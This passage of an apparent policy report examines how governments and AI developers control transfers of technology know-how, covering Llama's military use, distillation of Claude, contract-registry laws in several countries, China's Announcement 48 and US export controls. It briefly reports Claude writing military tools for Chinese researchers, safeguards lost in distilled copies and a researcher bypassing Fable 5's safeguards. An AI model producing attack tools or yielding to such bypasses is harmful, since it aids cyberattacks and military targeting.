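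The law behind such a licence is also uncertain. A licence is strongest when the owner could otherwise forbid copying, but courts have yet to settle whether copyright protects a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If it does not, the developer has only a contract, which may not bind someone who got the weights from a third party and never saw the licence.

### Llama and the Chinese military

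In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used a small version of Llama 2 to build a tool called ChatBIT. They trained the model further on military dialogues so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence. They had described this work in a paper that June. Meta said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could not stop the researchers.

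This use of Llama 2 came to light because the researchers published their work, not through Meta's monitoring. A military laboratory that kept quiet would have left no trace. Meta considered the use a breach of its licence, but it is doubtful whether it was harmful. Llama 2 was already an old model, the military supplied the specialised data itself, and nobody showed that ChatBIT gave commanders a new ability.

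A few days after the report, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and it later extended the permission to allied governments. A licensor can always make exceptions to its own licence, so the ban on military use had only ever protected the public from AI use by militaries that Meta had not approved and that chose to obey the ban.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) warned in *Mind the Gap* that adversaries could adapt widely available commercial models for surveillance and for choosing targets. They argued that limits on publishing weights were futile, because attackers can extract a good deal from a hosted model through its answers alone. They wanted governments to focus on the training data, especially personal data.

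The campaigns of 2026 support part of the argument, since Chinese developers evidently did extract useful abilities through Claude's answers. But "futile" is too strong. A distiller gets an imitation, needs fresh access for each new skill, and can lose its accounts at any time, whereas someone who has downloaded Llama has the original model permanently.

Since 2024 Llama's licence has become less important to the Chinese military, because Chinese developers now publish strong models of their own. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen procurement notices from Chinese military bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model in the world when it came out in July 2026. American companies now depend on Chinese licences. Fortune reports that the programming company Cursor built a product using Kimi and that the delivery company DoorDash uses it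 for simpler work. According to the Chinese commerce ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups have urged Washington not to cut off access to such models.

### Watching users and its costs

Chinese military researchers have also used hosted models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that they had Claude write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, with Taiwan as the target, and draft specifications for anti-torpedo equipment. Meta learned of such work with Llama from the press, whereas Anthropic could see the requests, ban the accounts and warn the authorities. Anthropic could not take back the code Claude had already written, so hosted access limits the damage from forbidden uses but does not prevent them.

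Distillation weakens this advantage further. Anthropic can cut off access to Claude, but if a developer trains a model on Claude's answers and publishes the weights, nobody can cut off access to that model. Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to the copy, and that a distilled model can help with biological or hacking tasks even when the stolen exchanges contain little about them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the mechanism is plausible because general reasoning is useful for almost any task. An attacker could download the copy, though no published account shows that one has.

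Closer monitoring would catch more distillers, but it would also expose more of what ordinary users do. Anthropic could establish that Moonshot and DeepSeek were relaying requests only by examining material from people who had never chosen to deal with Anthropic. Xiaomi's traffic contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users. Khlaaf and colleagues worry that commercial collections of personal data can serve as intelligence, and this concern applies to a developer's records too.

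Researchers are particularly likely to look like distillers. Someone measuring a model's safety may send thousands of nearly identical questions and ask it to explain its reasoning. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because false applicants most often used those routes. Honest researchers with little money need the same routes.

False alarms are as hard to avoid here as in Google's monitoring of file transfers. Suppose that distillers hold 5,000 of a developer's 10 million accounts, and that its filter wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000. The filter will flag about 10,000 honest accounts, twice the number held by distillers. If the developer asks these users for identification, most can clear themselves by giving up some privacy. NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive.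 An honest researcher who was wrongly flagged would not know that the answers had been altered, and might publish results based on them.

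## Countries that require technology contracts to be reported or approved

When customers break an AI developer's terms, the developer decides what to do and whom to tell. Some governments require companies to report certain technology contracts, or to get permission for them, rather than rely on this kind of private judgement. These systems provide some evidence of what happens when a state sees the contracts, although the oldest had nothing to do with security.

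### Registries built to save money

In the late 1960s several Latin American governments suspected that local companies were paying too much for foreign technology, and that subsidiaries were using royalties to send profits to their parent companies. Colombia set up a royalties committee in 1967. At the end of 1970 the Andean Pact, a trade bloc of Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, adopted a common rule that required companies importing technology to submit their contracts to a national authority. The authority could reject clauses that banned exports or forced the buyer to get its supplies from the licensor. Mexico opened a registry in 1973, and unregistered contracts had no legal effect there.

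Constantine Vaitsos, an economist who advised the Andean Pact, reported that Colombia's committee had considered 395 contracts by mid-1971 and rejected 61 of them, about 15%. It renegotiated many of the others and cut royalties by around 40%, saving some $8 million a year. Officials could do this partly because they had read hundreds of contracts and knew what other companies had paid, while a manufacturer might negotiate one licence in ten years.

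The committee could control only the prices it saw. Vaitsos also found that foreign drug companies charged their Colombian subsidiaries far more than the world price for ingredients, so a company that lost its royalties could get the money back by overcharging its subsidiary.

Brazil's patent office, INPI, has examined technology contracts since the 1970s. For most of that time, a company could not send royalties abroad or deduct them from its taxes unless it registered the contract. The rule needed few inspectors because foreign licensors had to make sure the contract was registered in order to be paid. A 2021 law ended the link between registration and payments abroad, which removed one of the main reasons to register.

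For decades INPI also treated secret know-how as something a company sold rather than rented out. It therefore refused clauses that made the Brazilian company stop using the know-how when the contract ended, and it usually allowed a duty of secrecy to last only about five years after that. This approach made sense for a government that wanted technology to spread through its own industry, but it was bad for licensors worried about onward transfer, because INPI reviewed their contracts and struck out clauses meant to prevent leaks. INPI dropped the approach in 2023.

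Approval also took time. Japan had a similar system for technology imports after the Second World War. In 1953 the company that later became Sony agreed to pay the American firm Western Electric $25,000 for a licence to make transistors, then waited months for the trade ministry to release the foreign currency because officials doubted that such a small company could use the technology.

In all of these systems, officials examined technology coming into the country. They asked whether the price was fair, and had little reason to ask who else might obtain the know-how. Most Latin American governments relaxed or abolished their registries in the 1980s and 1990s, when they wanted more foreign investment.

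### Britain and the Manchester sensors

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, mainly covers company purchases. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, one of which is AI. But the Act also covers assets, including ideas, information and techniques that have economic value. Gaining the right to use such an asset can count as acquiring control of it, so an ordinary licence of secret know-how can come under the Act even if no shares are bought.

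The parties to a licence may notify the government but do not have to. A minister can call in a deal for review up to five years after it takes place, but only within six months of the government learning of it, so a cautious licensor has a reason to notify first. The notice describes the parties, the asset and the terms of the deal. Officials have 30 working days to decide whether to look further, and then up to 75 more, so a difficult case can take about five months without an agreed extension. A person who disobeys the minister's final order faces up to five years in prison, and a business faces a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

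The first deal a minister blocked under the Act was a licence. Engineers at the University of Manchester had developed vision sensors called SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, which have a small processor in every pixel. The sensors can analyse an image themselves instead of sending the whole picture to a separate computer, which saves time and power in a robot or drone. The university planned to license the know-how to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which wanted to develop, make and sell products based on it. On 20 July 2022 the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, prohibited the deal because the technology could be used to build "defence or technological capabilities" that might threaten national security.

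The university had reportedly submitted the licence for review itself. This is the clearest example so far of a state seeing a know-how contract in time and stopping it, though a modest one. The government published no evidence that the company was working for the military, so the order rested on what the sensors could be used for, not on what this buyer intended. The Manchester engineers had also been describing their chips for years in scientific papers, which Chinese engineers can still read. The order withheld what was unpublished, such as the detailed designs and the help of the people who made them, which the Bucy task force's ranking suggests is most worth withholding.

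Know-how licences are a small part of what the government reviews. In the year to March 2023, the first full year, it received 866 notices, called in 65 deals and made 15 final orders. Five of those orders blocked or reversed a deal; one concerned a licence and the other four concerned companies. Notices have since risen to more than 1,100 a year. A refusal rate of well under 1% could mean that the government intervenes only where it must, or that dangerous deals seldom reach it. The figures can't show which is true, because they exclude licences that nobody submitted.

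Even companies with a clear duty to notify the government and wait for clearance sometimes failed to do so. Fifteen of the 866 notices asked the government to approve a purchase that had already been made. The government imposed no penalties that year. Most of these cases were probably oversights, but they involved purchases of shares, which are much easier to notice than a licence.

### Japan and South Korea

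Japan requires a permit to export listed technologies with military uses. An individual who exports one without a permit can go to prison for up to seven years, or ten if the technology concerns weapons of mass destruction. Since 30 December 2024, Japan has also had a reporting system for some technologies that are not on that list. The trade ministry began with ten technologies, including methods for making ceramic capacitors, carbon fibre and electron microscopes. A company must report before it agrees to transfer one of them for manufacture abroad, whether through a licence, a joint venture or its own factory.

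After a company files its report, officials ask who will receive the technology and how the company will keep it from spreading. They can suggest safeguards, such as keeping the most sensitive step in Japan. If they remain worried about military use, they can require the company to apply for a permit. Failing to report carries up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥500,000, a trivial sum for a large manufacturer.

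This is close to the arrangement that would be best under Shavell's model of two-sided ignorance, because the company and the ministry can compare what they know before the engineers leave. But the system is new, and the ministry has published little about how many reports it receives or how often it changes a deal. The choice of technologies also suggests that the ministry is concerned with more than weapons. Japanese companies are strong in all ten, and many worry about Chinese competitors.

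Under a law in force since 2007, South Korea's government designates "national core technologies". There are now more than 70, in fields such as chips, displays, batteries and ships. If the state helped pay for the research, the owner needs the industry minister's approval to export the technology. Otherwise the owner must report the export in advance, and the minister can stop it on national security grounds. A committee of officials and outside experts reviews the cases. Since July 2025, illegally taking a national core technology abroad for use there has carried at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won (between $4 million and $5 million).

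In July 2017 LG Display announced that it would build a factory in Guangzhou to make OLED panels, the thin screens in expensive televisions. The technology was on the list and had received state money. The government approved the plan at the end of December, about five months later. It told the company to strengthen its security, use more Korean materials and equipment, and make its next investment at home. Stronger security would help to prevent leaks, but the other two conditions protect Korean jobs and suppliers and would not have kept the technology from Chinese competitors.

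Reporting has not stopped leaks by other routes. South Korea's intelligence service counted 93 leaks of industrial technology to other countries between 2018 and 2022, over a third of them involving national core technologies. In 2023 prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive with using the company's secret plans to try to build a copy of its memory chip factory in China. The alleged scheme depended on hiring engineers and copying documents, and people planning such a scheme would not seek the minister's approval. The count includes only detected leaks, so it shows that evasion is common enough to matter but not how much the law prevented.

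### China's three categories

China's system is the broadest of these. Regulations in force since 2002 define technology exports to include patent sales and licences, transfers of secret know-how, and technical services, so they cover training and consulting as well as documents. The rules divide technologies into three categories, and the commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of the prohibited and restricted ones.

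Nobody may export a prohibited technology. To export a restricted one, the exporter first applies to the commerce authorities, who have 30 working days to review the proposal with the science authorities. If they approve it, they issue a letter of intent, and only then may the exporter begin substantive negotiations with the foreign customer. After the parties sign a contract, the exporter submits it to the authorities, who have another 15 working days to decide on the licence. The contract takes effect on the day the licence is issued. Requiring approval before negotiations addresses one problem with confidentiality agreements, which is that the would-be buyer has already seen the secret by the time talks fail.

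Technology that is neither prohibited nor restricted can be exported freely, but the exporter must register the contract, generally within 60 days. The contract is valid even if it isn't registered. As in Brazil for many years, the main pressure to register is financial, because the company needs the certificate when it deals with banks, tax offices and customs. Exporting a prohibited technology, or a restricted one without a licence, can lead to a fine of one to five times the unlawful gains, and in serious cases to prosecution.

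Officials have revised the catalogue many times since 2001, and some revisions came when they were useful to Beijing. In August 2020, while the American government was trying to force the sale of the video app TikTok, they added technology for recommending content to individual users. TikTok's Chinese owner then needed Beijing's permission to sell the part of the app that a buyer would most want. In July 2025 they added methods for making battery cathodes and extracting lithium and gallium, and removed restrictions on traditional Chinese building techniques (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*). According to a note to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the battery additions suggest that China is confident it leads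 the world in this field. That seems right, because a country gains little by restricting a technology that its customers can buy elsewhere.

### Announcement 48

By July 2026 Beijing was considering controls on AI models. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, describes a conflict between China's policy of spreading its open models worldwide and its growing worry about how the more advanced ones could be used in a cyberattack. Announcement 48, the proposal that followed on 16 October, partly reflects both the policy and the worry.

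Under *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official text from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), the catalogue would gain 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries proposed to prohibit 14 of these and restrict the other 26. The prohibited items include AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI that helps people find security weaknesses would be restricted, presumably because defenders need it too.

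Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, summarises an explanation of the controls from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. A large model would come under the controls if its training took more than 10^26 operations, if it had more than 2 trillion parameters, or if its abilities ranked among the top ten in the world. Models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would be restricted whatever their size, and those trained on "core data", a more sensitive class, could not be exported. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) would be restricted above a set level of performance, and barred from export if their main purpose was defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

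The computing threshold is high. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters that the model uses for each token, times the number of tokens. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about one thirtieth of the threshold. Newer models are larger, but Chinese developers are short of chips, so the ranking may catch models that the other two tests miss. The ranking is an awkward test, though, because somebody has to choose the benchmarks and a developer cannot know a model's rank until it has finished training it. A model could also drop to eleventh place because foreign competitors released better ones, yet remain just as useful to a criminal.

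A developer's use of a restricted model matters as much as the model itself. 谢 and 黄 report the ministry's answers on the main cases.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Uses technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Releases restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
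| Does joint research using foreign resources, or takes part in setting international standards | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on other computers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Offers access through an API, an app or a website | Not a technology export |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not a technology export |

With an automatic licence, the exporter files a form and can usually go ahead at once. A developer needs an ordinary licence to install a restricted model in one foreign hospital, but gets an automatic one to publish the weights for everyone, including criminal gangs. This is odd if the aim is to keep AI away from malicious users. The rules make more sense as industrial policy, because open models have won Chinese developers many users abroad. There is also a good argument that researchers everywhere benefit from open models and can find their faults.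 The lightweight versions create a smaller gap of the same kind, since their weights leave China inside people's phones and a skilled user may be able to extract them.

The final list is not yet in force. The period for public comment ended on 15 November, and no final version had appeared by early December 2026. But one part of the announcement took effect on the day of publication. Until the new catalogue is in force, a company must register before it exports any of the 40 technologies, including exports that it has already begun. MOFCOM lists three situations that require registration, and can add others by notice:

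- a transfer of ownership to someone abroad, such as the sale of a patent
- a licence to use Chinese technology abroad
- a change that puts the technology's owner, or whoever controls it, in foreign hands

The form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. Officials therefore learn the basic facts of a know-how licence before the know-how leaves, whereas British officials do so only if someone volunteers the information. But these items would not show how the recipient will protect the technology or which subcontractors will handle it.

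According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed registration by 22 October, six days after the announcement, and had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately confirmed this. If it is true, the delay was very short, at least for two national champions that the government wants to succeed abroad. The quoted wording also suggests that the companies received permission, although on paper they only had to report. A company may well treat a ministry's acknowledgement of its report as permission if the ministry can decide later what to prohibit.

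The ministry said the new controls were meant to serve both security and cooperation, and denied aiming them at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents them as part of a contest with Washington. Security, cooperation and rivalry could all be reasons for the controls. The ban on tools for writing malicious code is one of the few rules in these countries that officials have justified by the danger of a malicious third party, and it would be worth having even if the rest of the list served only commercial purposes.

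### Meta and Manus

The sale of Manus closely resembles the third situation on the registration form, in which a foreign buyer takes control of the owner. According to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), Manus's developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan and laid off staff in China when it moved to Singapore. Meta bought Manus on 29 December. In January the commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with technology export rules, among others.

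The April 2026 order to undo the deal was based on a different law, China's measures for reviewing the security of foreign investments. The measures took effect in January 2021, and the planning agency and the commerce ministry administer them together. They cover direct and indirect investments in fields that include key technologies. If the reviewers prohibit an investment that has already been made, the investor must sell its shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the investment.

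An American company that buys a Singaporean one is not obviously investing in China. The best argument for Beijing is that Chinese staff developed the technology in China, so moving the headquarters a few months before the sale should not put the technology outside Beijing's authority. The best argument for Meta is that a company can lawfully move abroad, and that without a clear limit in the rule, buyers cannot know how many years must pass after the move. No court has ruled on either argument. ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Beijing cited national security but did not publish detailed reasons, and that Meta maintained the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

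Meta obeyed the order anyway. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to phase the product out, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, describes a complete break in operations and data sharing. On 11 August Manus announced that it was independent again. It told some users that it would delete anything they had created since the purchase and gave them until 23 August to save copies.

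China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) describes the end of Meta's acquisition of Manus as a rare unwinding of a major cross-border technology deal. It was an impressive display of state power. China had no obvious way to force Meta, a California company, to give up Manus, which is in Singapore, but Meta earns a great deal from Chinese advertisers, and Manus's founders had their own ties to China.

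It was much weaker as a way of recovering know-how. For more than five months, Meta's engineers could work with Manus's engineers and use its systems. Meta could return the shares, close the accounts and delete the files, but its staff still know whatever they learned about how Manus built its agents. The reported deletions concerned users' data. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much Meta learned. It may well have learned little that was new to its engineers, since Manus was best known for a well-made product that used other companies' models, and in that case there was not much to recover.

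The order may also change what future founders do. Some will stay in China and keep their technology there, as Beijing presumably hopes. Others may start their companies abroad so that Chinese officials have no record of them.

### Companies classify themselves

In all these countries, the government depends on the company to recognise that its technology is covered. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that exporters must judge for themselves whether a technology falls within the temporary registration rules, though they may consult the ministries if they have difficulty.

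An honest company can judge fairly well whether it is exporting a listed technology when the process has a number attached, such as a training run of 10^26 operations. This is much harder for know-how that has no such number. A developer that sends two engineers to teach a foreign partner how to choose training data is probably exporting something, but courts in trade secret cases spend years deciding whether such knowledge is a specific technology or general skill. Officials may not do better, as the Malaysian licensing board found with the centrifuge parts.

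Dishonest companies can evade these rules by not disclosing their contracts. The penalties are large in South Korea and potentially large in China, but the chance of detection is low because a licence between two private parties leaves little evidence for an inspector to find. Linking the paperwork to payments, as Brazil did and China does, raises that chance at almost no cost. This works for royalties that pass through a bank, but not when the buyer pays through an affiliate, gives something other than money in return, or hires the engineer and calls the payment a salary.

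These systems are therefore best at catching deals between respectable parties that had not thought about security, or had thought about it and wanted an official answer. The Manchester licence was one such deal. Catching these deals is useful because a malevolent buyer needs a supplier, which will often be a respectable company or university that believes its customer is ordinary. SCOPE's managers might have welcomed an official asking who needed the parts. But the official would need intelligence about the buyer, because a form filled in by the seller contains only what the seller believes.

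### Security review for economic ends

Colombia's committee said openly that it wanted cheaper technology. Later governments have usually justified their rules on security grounds, but the conditions on LG Display's factory show that a review can easily serve both purposes when an official has the power to refuse approval.

Announcement 48, for example, restricts solar technologies, including the engineering of polysilicon production lines with a capacity of at least 30,000 tonnes a year. Polysilicon is the raw material of most solar panels, and a line of that size makes enough for more than ten gigawatts of panels annually. The ministry says, correctly, that solar power has growing uses in space, defence and unmanned vehicles, but that output is far more than anyone could put on satellites or drones. The threshold fits a country that wants to keep foreign competitors from building large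 solar industries, since a military customer could manage with a much smaller line, which would stay free to export.

The solar rules are nevertheless well designed in one respect. 谢 and 黄 report that, according to the ministry, the technology often leaves the country when a supplier exports a production line and then installs, adjusts and improves it. A supplier that does such work must apply for a technology licence. Officials have recognised that the know-how a supplier teaches matters more than the equipment it sells. In 1976 the Bucy task force complained that American officials had failed to recognise this.

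In biomedicine, by contrast, the ministry proposed to prohibit the export of certain platforms for making cell and gene therapies, but exempted licences to foreign companies and contract research and manufacturing. Chinese biotechnology companies earn much of their income from such deals. A licence can transfer as much know-how as a sale, so the exemption makes more sense if the ministry is worried about who owns the process rather than who learns it.

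Governments can reasonably reply that a country that loses its chip or battery industry may later be unable to supply its own army, and that officials who wait for proof of a military link will usually be too late. But the same argument could justify protecting almost any successful industry, and outsiders cannot check how well it applies because none of these governments publishes full reasons for its decisions. Governments' mixed motives also affect how accurately companies report. A firm that thinks officials will use its filing to demand a domestic factory or protect a competitor has good reason to describe its technology as slightly less advanced than it is.

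## United States controls on AI knowledge, from 2018 to November 2026

The United States does not generally require companies to report or register technology contracts. But in nuclear power and weapons, American companies have long had to tell officials about many of their know-how deals in advance. These older rules are a useful standard for judging the AI rules of the past eight years.

### Permission to teach

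The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars anyone under American jurisdiction from helping to produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad, even indirectly, without authorisation. The Energy Department applies the ban through a regulation called Part 810, which covers technical assistance as well as documents. An engineer who flies abroad to advise a reactor operator may therefore need authorisation even if she carries no documents.

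When the Department of Energy learns of a deal depends on the technology and the country. The Department has authorised in advance most work on ordinary power reactors in several dozen countries, and a company doing such work must report it within 30 days of starting. In the report, the company names the customer, describes the job and confirms that the customer has agreed to limits on passing the technology to others. For work in China and many other countries, and for uranium enrichment anywhere, the company must apply before it starts. The energy secretary can approve the work only with the State Department's agreement and after finding that it would not harm American interests.

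Prosecutors don't have to show that the recipient wanted a bomb. Allen Ho, an American engineer with a small consulting firm, recruited experts from the US nuclear industry to advise a Chinese state-owned power company without authorisation. He pleaded guilty in January 2017 and was sentenced to two years in prison. Prosecutors called it the first case under that part of the Act, which was by then more than 60 years old. They said the scheme had begun in 1997, almost two decades before they charged him, so breaches of even a clear duty to ask first can go unnoticed for a long time.

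For weapons technology, officials see the contract. An American company that wants to train a foreign one to make a missile part must first send the State Department the proposed agreement, which must forbid onward transfer without the Department's approval. Loral and Hughes got into trouble for advising China on its failed rockets without State Department licenses.

Both systems work partly because a reactor or a missile is easy to recognise. They are also slow. A Part 810 application can take more than a year, and American reactor companies complain that they lose orders to foreign competitors while they wait. An AI training method could be out of date before such a review ended.

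### The clause that Congress dropped

Congress came close to creating something similar for advanced technology in general. In November 2017 Senator John Cornyn and others introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), a bill to strengthen the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). CFIUS, a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases for security risks, but at the time it could look only at deals that might give a foreigner control of an American business. Cornyn and his allies thought Chinese companies were getting the same know-how through joint ventures and licences, which CFIUS could not review.

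The first draft therefore extended review to a US "critical technology company" that contributed both intellectual property and associated support to a foreign person "through any type of arrangement, such as a joint venture". It exempted ordinary customer relationships and left the details to later regulations.

The clause was well targeted. It would have covered a manual that came with two engineers but not a patent licence that came with no help, which is roughly where the Bucy task force had drawn the line between dangerous and harmless transfers in 1976. It would also have covered deals like AMD's licence to its Chinese joint ventures.

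IBM led the opposition, and General Electric and several technology trade associations also objected. In January 2018, IBM's Christopher Padilla told the Senate Banking Committee that companies selling computers and services abroad regularly combine intellectual property with support, so CFIUS might have to review thousands of routine deals. CFIUS had received about 240 notices in 2017. IBM also argued that export controls already existed for this purpose, and that if only the United States reviewed such deals, customers would buy from European and Japanese companies instead. IBM had its own interest in the matter because it had licensed processor technology to Chinese partners, but its point about the number of reviews was fair.

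Supporters of the clause replied that export controls apply mostly to technologies already on a list, while CFIUS can judge each deal and partner individually. But by May 2018 the Senate committee had removed the clause, and the bill instead required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and control their export. President Trump signed the bill in August 2018.

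FIRRMA widened investment review to cover some minority stakes that give a foreign investor access to unpublished technical information. The review does not cover a licensee who receives the same information without buying shares.

The substitute provision was slow to produce results. In November 2018 Commerce asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including AI. More than two years later it had not identified a single technology under the provision, according to *Technology Protection*, a chapter in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). In January 2020 Commerce had placed a temporary control on one narrow kind of AI software, for training neural networks to analyse images of the ground, but it did so under a separate procedure.

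NSCAI partly blamed the lack of technical staff at the Commerce, Treasury and State Departments. The task was also difficult because a list entry for "machine learning" would have covered much of the software industry, while an entry for one specific method would not have covered newer ones. The dropped clause would have let officials examine a worrying deal before anyone had defined the technology.

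### Shares and personal data

Since January 2025, Treasury rules have restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company developing an AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. If the model is below those limits but above 10^23 operations, the investor must notify the Treasury, but can do so up to 30 days after closing the deal. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 and gave the Treasury until 2027 to issue new regulations.

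These rules do not cover a licence that involves no investment. When the Treasury first described its plans in 2023, it said it did not intend to cover intellectual property licensing. If an American developer teaches a Chinese company how to train a large model, the rules can apply when the developer takes shares as payment or puts its methods into a joint venture, but not when it takes royalties, although the Chinese engineers learn the same things.

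Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has banned or restricted deals that would give China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries access to large amounts of sensitive personal data about Americans, such as genomes, health records or locations. A company that sells such data to a buyer in any other foreign country must include a contract term that bars the buyer from reselling it to those countries, and must report any known or suspected violation within 14 days.

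That design is useful for controlling onward transfer, because the seller has to tell the government about a breach it might have preferred to settle quietly. But the rule protects people's privacy, so whether it covers a file depends on whose data the file contains, not on what an AI model could learn from it. The rule does not cover a simulated accounting office with invented clients, or most of the RL environments that American vendors reportedly sold to Chinese developers.

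### Model weights, controlled on paper

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration put model weights under export control for the first time. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) mainly rationed AI chips among countries, but it also added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. China's commerce ministry later proposed the same threshold for its own controls.

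A developer needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world. The main exemption, set out in eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, let companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally receive the weights without a licence if they kept them in a sufficiently secure facility outside countries under an American arms embargo. The control also covered models that foreigners trained abroad in data centres using American-controlled chips, and later modifications of those models.

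For contracts to transfer model weights, 4E091 was fairly similar to Part 810. Officials would have learned who was getting the weights before the transfer, unless the recipient was a company they already trusted. But the entry covered only the weights, so an engineer could have explained an entire training recipe to a foreign company without needing a licence under it.

Some less noticed provisions of the BIS rule went further. The rule offered data centre operators a way to buy American chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they met conditions on their security and business ties. Approved operators had to tell the government about all their cooperative activities, such as joint ventures, with companies from arms-embargoed countries. They could have no ties, including research and development agreements, to certain foreign military and intelligence users. They also had to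 protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" at the same high level of security as the weights. Officials would have learned of some know-how contracts through these conditions, although the one on joint ventures did not specify that operators had to report before the work began.

The control on weights would have weakened as developers published stronger models. The rule did not apply to published weights, and a developer could also ask BIS to confirm that a closed model was exempt because it had taken less computation than would be needed to match the best published one. This was sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download an equally good one, but it meant that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek could have gradually loosened the control on American closed models by releasing better open ones.

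The government never enforced the rule. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not apply it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes protests from industry and from American allies, many of which would have faced limits on how many chips they could buy. But the rule's text stayed in the federal regulations, which still contained the exemption for weights in August 2026.

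BIS formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists what was removed: the 4E091 entry, the extension to foreign-trained models, the definition of model weights, and a warning to cloud companies to ask whether a foreign customer planned to export the model it was training. Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, welcomes the repeal because he considers policing numbers on servers around the world to be central planning. Even if the chip quotas were too ambitious, it seems odd to drop the weights control with them, since weights are the AI know-how that is easiest to define and fastest to copy.

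### A letter to one company

Five months before the repeal, the Commerce Department had tried a much more drastic control, using an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that particular exports now need a licence. Commerce can send such a letter without publishing a rule or waiting for comments. The letter that Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026 required a licence for any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, to use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone.

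A report from a competitor had prompted the letter. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials. The officials feared that attackers could use the model to find unknown weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the same method worked on models that had been on the market for months, in which case the letter left much of the danger in place.

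Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the legal basis for this action. Commerce relied partly on the 2018 provision on emerging technologies, which had replaced the clause dropped from FIRRMA. Congress had chosen in 2018 to list technologies rather than review individual deals, but in 2026 officials used the list provision to control one company's dealings with its customers. Commerce also relied on a rule that lets it require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

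The most disputed step was to treat use of a model through an API as a "release" of technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no code or controlled technology. Companies had built their businesses on those opinions, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out.

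Mayer Brown raises three other objections. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, but the letter did not identify the item for which Fable or Mythos was needed. The military intelligence rule concerns specific countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to a Canadian as much as to a Chinese officer. Finally, Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked it. This objection is the weakest, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

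The government's position has some merit. If a model can write a working cyberattack on request, a foreign intelligence service that can query it has little need for the weights. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supported the concern about military intelligence. But if a model's answer counts as released technology, every foreign user's account is a small know-how contract, and the government would have to license millions of them or choose which to ignore.

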